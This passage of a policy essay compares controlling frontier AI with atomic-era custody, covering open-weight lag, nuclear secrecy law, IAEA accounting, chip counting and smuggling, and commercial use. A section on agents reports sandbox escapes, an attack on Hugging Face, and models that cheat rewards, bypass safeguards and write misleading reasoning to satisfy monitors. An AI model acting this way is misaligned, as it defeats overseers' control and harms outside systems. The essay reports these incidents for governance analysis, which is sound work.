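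Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach any given level of ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took less than a quarter as many and scores 141. The 15-point difference is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

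Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out about five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 may not have been trained entirely independently, because the NSA, CISA and the FBI list GPT-5 among the models that Moonshot distilled.

Even so, leading remains expensive. The companies with the most compute also use the better methods, and they can run more experiments to find new ones. A follower who learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

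For a custodian, the important question may be who can acquire a particular dangerous capability, and the cost of acquiring it keeps falling regardless of where the frontier is. Fissile material also became cheaper to make, notably when centrifuges replaced the energy-intensive plants that first enriched uranium, but that took decades.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

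Open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity matters more to governments than their average lag across all skills. In August, the UK's AI safety institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

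If open models continue to trail closed ones by a few months to a year, keeping a closed model's weights perfectly secure would deny its general level of ability to everyone else for about that long. Whether the lag persists depends partly on which models a few companies choose to release openly. Meta championed open release in 2024 and has since moved towards closed models, though it plans to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of a similar shift. Baidu moved towards open release after DeepSeek published R1's weights.

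### Secrecy in the atomic case

The American government guarded atomic information as well as atomic bombs, so a fair comparison with AI has to include both. Physicists began the secrecy themselves in 1940, when Leo Szilard and others started to hold back papers that might help Germany, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water instead (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*), but they never obtained enough of it.

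The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material. The 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from public sources. People who share it can go to prison if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

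These controls did not stop wartime espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and his colleague Theodore Hall independently passed on some of the same information. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that the spying saved it a year or two.

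The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government conceded that the separate facts were public but argued that nobody had put certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren, with some misgivings, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. That September, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article.

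Morland's readers still could not build a hydrogen bomb, because setting one off takes an atomic bomb, which requires fissile material. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, drew the same conclusion from his own work and said he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

### Weights as information and finished product

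The argument for treating AI differently is that weights are both the information and the finished product. They are ready to run, whereas a bomb still has to be built from its design. On this view, publishing a model is like handing out working bombs that recipients can duplicate.

This is largely right about weights but does not apply to everything that spreads. Training methods are closer to what Fuchs gave away, since a developer who learns a rival's methods still needs chips, data and months of work. Distilled answers reduce the data and compute required, but the recipient still has to train a model on them. Of the three routes, only open release provides a model that is ready to use.

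Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, just as a thief would. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chip that AI models use. A country without such chips can download a frontier-scale model but cannot do much with it. A single dangerous project needs few chips, though, and the number needed keeps falling. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and people now run small open-weight models on ordinary computers.

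Skill and data also matter, because a general model may need further training before it is good at a specialised task, and somebody has to choose the examples and check the results. Some kinds of harm also require physical materials. Someone who gets excellent advice from a model on building a nuclear bomb still lacks plutonium, as Phillips did in 1976. In cyberattacks, by contrast, the model can do much of the work itself.

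### Whether Restricted Data rules could reach a model

Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources, as Morland did. It is less clear whether the weights themselves would be Restricted Data. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, some or all of its weights might have been born secret during training. If the developer of a closed model could reliably filter out such answers, the born-secret rule might apply only to the answers. Developers who have warned publicly about nuclear risks from AI may find it hard to deny that they had reason to expect harm.

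The rule would still be of limited use. It covers nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model's ability to break into computers or design a virus. Judge Warren's order does not bind other courts. Prosecutors have been reluctant to rely on the rule because a trial can expose more secrets. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under espionage law with passing documents to Israel, even though some of the documents contained Restricted Data.

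Congress could create a similar category for AI research, but Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They base this partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, and acknowledge that the law is unsettled.

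If they are right, a law requiring approval before model weights are released would have a reasonable chance in court, but a ban on publishing the research that lets others train their own models might be struck down.

### The case for leaving open weights alone

Whether the government should restrict open weights is a separate question. Open weights clearly benefit research, including safety research, because people who have them can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer. The comparison of R1 with its students depended on this kind of access. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adds that open weights let less wealthy groups take part in AI development, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let users such as hospitals keep their data to themselves.

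Gomes argues that restrictions may also move risk elsewhere, because people who lose access to open models may turn to unofficial copies or foreign providers that Western regulators cannot supervise. This is plausible, but much of his evidence concerns other things, such as chip smuggling and employees who use chatbots their employers have banned. He has better evidence that closed models are also vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can change that service, while a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

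Restrictions by one country would also leave other countries' models available, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The analyst Ben Thompson wants the United States to compete with them by making distillation easier. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes his proposal for a law against terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. That would help smaller developers catch up, but Anthropic warns that a model's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it. Its research found that distilled models can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects.

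In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. That lag can give governments time to prepare. If a closed model proves to have a dangerous ability and nobody restricts open release, current estimates suggest that governments would have roughly four to ten months before anyone could download a model that matched it.

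## What can be counted: fissile material, copies and chips

In 1947, David Lilienthal told President Truman that the United States had about 13 atomic bombs, a count that anyone with keys to the vaults could have repeated. A government that wanted similar knowledge of frontier AI would also have to count something, most obviously copies of a model's weights and the chips that train and run models. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades learning how well this kind of counting works and where it fails, so their methods are a good standard for judging counts of copies and chips.

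### The material balance

A finished bomb core is easy to count, but most fissile material passes through factories as liquid, powder and scrap. Operators have to weigh it and analyse samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its system, the operator of a plant draws up a balance for a defined area over a set period:

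material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock the plant should have according to its books. Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include losses such as radioactive decay. The closing stock is what the operator measures. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should end with 550 kg. If the operator measures 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

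Where nuclear material is kept only as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the physical inventory to match the records exactly and investigates any difference. In a plant that processes material in bulk, it expects some difference, because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in the equipment. The measured amount can even be slightly larger than the recorded amount.

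The IAEA judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, which helps explain why the figure for plutonium is higher than the 6.19 kg in Fat Man's core. The IAEA also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, because that determines how quickly inspectors must notice a loss.

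| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The accounts are less exact than the equation suggests. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. According to the IPFM, an international panel of experts on fissile materials, Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. At that rate, a 1% error in one year's accounts would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The thirteen bombs Lilienthal reported to Truman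 would have needed roughly as much plutonium, assuming cores like Fat Man's.

The 1% is a standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, the accounts would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three, even without any theft. An inspector who wanted a false alarm only one year in 20 would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg, and a theft of exactly that much would have an even chance of going undetected.

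Balancing the books more often reduces the error. A month's output at Rokkasho would be about 670 kg and the error roughly 7 kg, so a sudden large theft would stand out. A series of small thefts, which the IAEA calls "protracted diversion", might not. Because accounting can miss thefts, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Once they have measured a container, an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened it since. They also have to watch for operators who replace missing material with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspection is over.

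### From 13 cores to hundreds of tonnes

Accountancy on this scale became necessary because fissile material stopped being scarce. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014), Japan had 9.3 tonnes of plutonium at home and about 35 tonnes in France and the United Kingdom. Together, these stocks were around 9% of the world's stockpile, which implies a world total of nearly 500 tonnes, or more than 60,000 significant quantities. Japan has no nuclear weapons and intended to use the plutonium as reactor fuel.

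No agency could keep all the world's fissile material in its own vaults, the way the AEC kept the bomb cores in 1947. Many countries own such material and some use it every day, so control has come to depend on inspecting what others hold.

Plutonium's scarcity explains why one civilian agency could hold everything, but nuclear controls outlasted that scarcity, partly because plutonium can be counted however much of it there is. Anyone who takes 8 kg from a store leaves 8 kg less behind, whether the store held 80 kg or 80 tonnes. This history complicates the argument that atomic custody worked because plutonium was scarce and therefore cannot work for AI.

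### Sites missing from the accounts

The worst failures of nuclear inspection came from secret facilities rather than measurement error. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record and found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a country's civilian nuclear material. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built facilities that did not appear in the accounts. Some of Iraq's secret programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and it was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

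The IAEA had designed those agreements to check whether a country's declarations were correct, and had much less power to check whether they were complete. After Iraq, it negotiated additional agreements that let inspectors visit undeclared places. Baker found no known major failure where countries had also accepted the additional agreements, although these have been in force for a much shorter time. Inspectors still depend heavily on intelligence agencies. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, it did so mainly because those agencies had tipped it off.

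Inspectors who get into a suspicious site can look for the particles that nuclear work leaves behind, which are hard to clean up. The IAEA found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran. Inspectors can also use material accounts to expose a false declaration. When they first went to North Korea, they worked out that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

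### Why copies of a model do not balance

One could write the same equation for copies of a model's weights. The opening number, plus copies made, minus copies deleted, should equal the closing number. But the equation would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, and the count still balances.

The equation for plutonium compares records with a physical stock that exists independently of them, while the equation for weights mostly compares records with other records. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so if a thief's copying does not appear in the logs, there is no shortfall to reveal it.

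An auditor can confirm that a particular server holds the registered version of a model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Hashes are much less useful for finding other copies, even on the developer's own machines, because fine-tuning a model slightly or storing its numbers less precisely changes the hash completely while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Since the auditor also has no way to search machines that nobody has told them about, an audit cannot establish that there are no other copies.

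The same problem affects disarmament. Baker quotes a US intelligence chief as saying that the United States and Russia eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Each missile that inspectors saw destroyed was one fewer in the world. If inspectors watched a developer delete a model, they would learn only that one copy was gone.

A secret copy of a model is harder to find than undeclared plutonium, though the difference is partly one of degree because plutonium is hard to find too. A secret bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which can be detected, whereas a copied model becomes conspicuous only if someone uses a great many chips to run it for the public or to train a successor.

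### Chips and uranium

For this reason, researchers have focused on counting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares them with uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 to a level suitable for reactors or bombs. In AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both include a step that a government could monitor.

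Chips are clearly easier to control than uranium in one respect, because some steps in making advanced AI chips depend on a single company. By comparison, an international group of nuclear suppliers keeps a list of controlled equipment, and between six and 59 manufacturers make each item on it that also has civilian uses. But chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them with the instruments they use for nuclear material.

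Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This has large consequences for accounting. Uranium ends up inside the bomb, so a complete account of the uranium also covers the bombs that somebody could have made from it. Chips stay in their racks after training, so an inspector who counts them learns nothing about where the model's weights have gone, and the same chips can train another model the following month.

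A chip count measures what the owner could do from now on. It would help in estimating who might train the next frontier model and how widely someone could offer access to a stolen one. It is of little use for tracking existing models. Sastry and colleagues similarly find no obvious nuclear parallel to published weights, because anyone who downloads them can skip the training that required the chips.

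### Whether anyone can withhold chips

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It describes the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel needs an excludable input, something the technology requires and its holders can keep from others. The essay argues that AI has none. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them across borders, the dominance of a few suppliers is temporary, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

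The evidence on smuggling has become much stronger since then. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

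Some of the evidence on chip smuggling comes from a crude version of nuclear accountancy. The IAEA compares what one plant says it shipped with what the next plant measures on arrival. Epoch AI did something similar with customs data and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling. This accounting is very imprecise by nuclear standards. The highest estimate of total smuggling is more than five times the lowest, whereas the IAEA expects a plutonium plant to lose track of no more than 1% of its material.

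Still, export controls can have a large effect even when some chips get through. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Export controls can't be credited with the whole difference, because China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined and might have bought fewer chips even in an open market.

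The essay's claim that the suppliers' dominance is temporary looks weaker now than in 2025, at least for the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China could supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

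Chinese developers can still do a lot with Huawei's chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. It adds that developers can train on the weaker chips at a higher cost. Withholding Nvidia's chips therefore makes developing frontier AI slower and more expensive for China, but not impossible.

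Restricting access to chips does exclude people, but not in the same way as restricting access to plutonium. Someone with half a significant quantity of plutonium probably cannot make a bomb, whereas someone with half the usual number of chips can train for twice as long or train a smaller model. The AI Frontiers essay is right about this difference. It notes that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

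The nearest thing to a significant quantity in AI law is probably the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". Ansari criticises the threshold for staying fixed while the field advances, and cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold. For dangerous capabilities, however, a fixed threshold becomes too high, because the computation needed to train a model to a given level keeps falling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b outscores GPT-4 but falls below the European threshold. The IAEA can keep its 8 kg figure unchanged for decades because it depends mostly on physics.

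The policy researcher Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls on chips suit a government that wants to watch or restrain the frontier, since the largest systems always need the most computing power. They work much less well for controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, because ordinary amounts of hardware will eventually be enough for it.

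### Renting chips in another country

A company does not have to own a chip, or even be in the same country, to use it. Chinese developers have been able to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, send in their data over the internet and take away the trained model. Customs records may correctly place those chips in Malaysia, for example, without showing who is using them. Nuclear material cannot be used remotely in this way, because a country that has its uranium enriched abroad still has to bring it home before using it.

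A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely.

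To enforce the rule, officials need to know not only where a chip is, as with an ordinary export ban, but also who is renting time on it, which can change from day to day. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a system of customer identity checks like those used by banks, and that without one it cannot know how China is using computing power. Ansari rates such checks as feasible in the near term for a single cloud company. But a customer can divide its work among several companies or countries so that no provider sees enough to become suspicious.

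### Estimating a data centre from above

The largest sites are hard to hide, and researchers without official access can estimate what is in them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures and public documents to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

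The chips are indoors, so the method depends on the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page describes how its analysts tracked the site building by building. They judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and smears of colour in the image showed that some cooling tower fans were turning. Another building had cooling towers by March 2026, but there was no visible water vapour and a crane still stood over it, so they didn't count it until May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. They then estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the power and from what Huawei could make. For August 2026, they estimated 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

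This work is impressive, and a government with better satellites and spies could presumably improve on it, but several of the steps are assumptions. The analysts inferred which Huawei chips are inside, and for some buildings they scaled the total by the whole district's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. Observing a cooling tower also doesn't reveal what the chips are computing or for whom.

Smaller sites are harder to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own survey of more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 companies found more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. These figures cover all data centres, and only some of that capacity serves AI. Horinger's 170 megawatts is less than 1% of the Chinese total.

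### In what sense computing power is spread out

Computing power has many users, but a few companies make and own most of it. This weakens the claim, often made in comparisons of AI with the bomb, that computing power is too widely spread for anyone to control. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. To make a rough inventory of most of the world's AI chips, the US government could start by asking these five American companies what they own.

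The other 29%, still a very large amount, belongs to AI developers, smaller cloud companies, governments and universities, among others. Nearly a fifth of the world's total has gone to countries other than the United States and China. The five large owners also rent out much of what they have, so a list of owners doesn't reliably show who is training what. The owner of a reactor usually knows what is in it, but a cloud company may know only that a customer has booked 10,000 chips for a month and is using a lot of electricity.

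Few places in the world could host the training run for a frontier model, but a small team could run a stolen model on a few dozen chips in an office building. A register of chips might therefore help to identify the next developer of a frontier model but miss nearly everyone who misuses an existing one.

### What inspectors and hardware could verify

Baker's argument for optimism concerns the first of those tasks. Suppose countries agreed to limit very large training runs. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identifier, and countries would declare where all their chips were. Inspectors at chip factories would monitor production machines, purchases of materials and all outgoing shipments. At data centres, they would choose identifiers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips.

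Random checks can reveal missing chips without a full count. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The calculation works because a chip, like a fuel assembly, cannot be in two places at once. As with plutonium, the check covers only what has been declared. To find undeclared chips, Baker would have inspectors search for hidden rooms, use satellites and follow up suspicions with short-notice visits. All of these methods have precedents in arms control, and Baker estimates that the inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

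Counting chips would not be enough, because the treaty would limit how people use them. Baker therefore makes the conclusion depend on two preparations and calls them "tall orders". Engineers would need to develop chips that let an inspector see how they have been used without revealing the owner's data or software. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections, which at first covered only research reactors.

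Three years later, most of the technical work was still undone. Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips through hardware and related records, and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. Cloud companies can already see from billing records who has rented how many chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

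A meter on the chip would be better evidence. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would spread about 10,000 security circuits across each chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip. Another proposal would enclose the chip together with a separate processor that checks everything going in and out. Neither proposal had a working prototype when Ansari wrote.

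With reliable meters, inspectors could draw up something close to a material balance for computation. They would multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours in the year, subtract declared work and idle time, and ask the owner to account for the rest. At full speed, Horinger's chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ simple operations in a year. A 1% gap in the account would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁵ if the chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed, which is a cautious assumption. The lower figure is the European threshold and about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At Colossus 2, a 1% gap would be about 14 times as large. An account as accurate as a good plutonium plant's could therefore miss a substantial training run, though probably not one at the frontier.

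Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, even if it can be defeated. This is a sensible standard for a data centre that inspectors visit, but it would do nothing about smuggled chips, because inspectors would not examine them.

Timing may be the greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies started now, the system would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. It would also depend on a handful of manufacturers still making nearly all of the world's advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that period is ending. The chips that companies have already bought have no such meters, but they will become obsolete within a few years.

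## Commercial use and ownership

The Atomic Energy Commission could store its bombs for years without reducing their value, but a frontier model is valuable only while it is running, so locking it up destroys most of its value. Frontier models also already belong to private companies with customers and shareholders, whereas in 1946 the government was dividing up control of weapons it had built itself.

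### A stored bomb and a running model

A government gets most of what it wants from a nuclear bomb while the bomb is in storage, and it would much rather the bomb were never detonated. A stored bomb deters an enemy who believes that the government could retrieve and use it in time. Deterrence depends on that belief, which is one reason military planners disliked the Atomic Energy Commission's handover procedure.

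A model in storage can't answer questions or earn money, and it goes out of date. After a year, it would probably be no better than open-weight models that anyone could download.

A government might still keep a model in reserve, for instance to attack an enemy's computer networks in a war, and an enemy that knew about it might be deterred. But the government would have to keep replacing the model, since defenders would be using newer models to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

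### What the models earn and who relies on them

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, which was about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, or $137 million a day. That rate had not grown for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

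Neither company can easily give up sales. OpenAI is still far from making a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, although it reports a profit of $1.6 billion excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. A developer ordered to lock up only its newest model could still sell older ones, but it would have to recover the cost of training the new model some other way. In June, after the government had intervened over Anthropic's models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned in an interview with Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research.

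The government would also be locking up something it uses. The Pentagon runs an internal AI platform called GenAI.mil, which began with Google's Gemini. In September 2026 it added special versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which three million people can use, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Later that month, officials said the platform had had more than two million users in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million of them are "power users", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". That phrase treats AI as a weapon, but armies normally restrict access to strategic weapons far more tightly than the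 Pentagon restricts GenAI.mil, which its staff use for office work.

A company that sells a model widely also ends up running it for some people who misuse it, so it has to screen its customers, which the AEC never had to do for its bombs. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At that rate, those customers would account for roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of its revenue in the first half of the year.

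### AI agents that got out of their tests

A running model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it carry out a series of steps, such as writing a program, running it and logging in to another computer. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a set of computers they try to isolate from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures in the weeks before 24 August. Anthropic also disclosed in its share prospectus cases in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

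An agent can attack other computers while its weights stay on the developer's servers, because it only has to send commands over a network. Securing the weights against theft therefore gives limited protection. A cap on outgoing data that made stealing the weights take months would still let an agent send many short messages every second, and an attack might need far fewer. Cutting the connection completely would be safer, but it would also prevent the agent from doing many of the jobs customers pay for, such as working on their computer systems.

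The British institute on the list is a government body with specialist staff, and it also had a containment failure. This matters for any plan to bring models into public ownership.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, attributes several of the year's worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, to unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that the companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control.

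Her sources blame two developments in particular. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and more capable models are better at earning its rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. Developers have also monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting, but the most advanced models increasingly leave reasoning out or write a misleading version that satisfies the monitor.

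The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account by examining the models. But the failures the companies themselves announced in the summer make it more credible. Some employees at the companies think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

One option under discussion is to reserve the strongest models for internal use. Companies could then sell products built with them, for instance for science or mathematics, without releasing the models to the public. Unlike a bomb in a vault, a model reserved this way would still be running. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

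Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company considers itself responsible for a model from training onwards, including how its own staff use it. It said it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right that withholding a model keeps it away from criminals and makes distillation harder. But withholding does nothing about an agent that escapes a test, and employees who use the model may give it access to the company's code and computers. Outsiders also learn less about a model they can't try. For that reason, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's managing director for US law and policy, wants companies to be required to report incidents and the government to see more of how they use models internally.

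### Who owned the atom

The AEC owned the fissile material it guarded, which put it in a stronger position than a guard of someone else's property. The 1946 Act gave it title to the country's fissile material, including any produced later. The government had to pay just compensation to people who already owned some or who lawfully made it in privately financed research. The AEC also owned the plants that produced fissile material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore.

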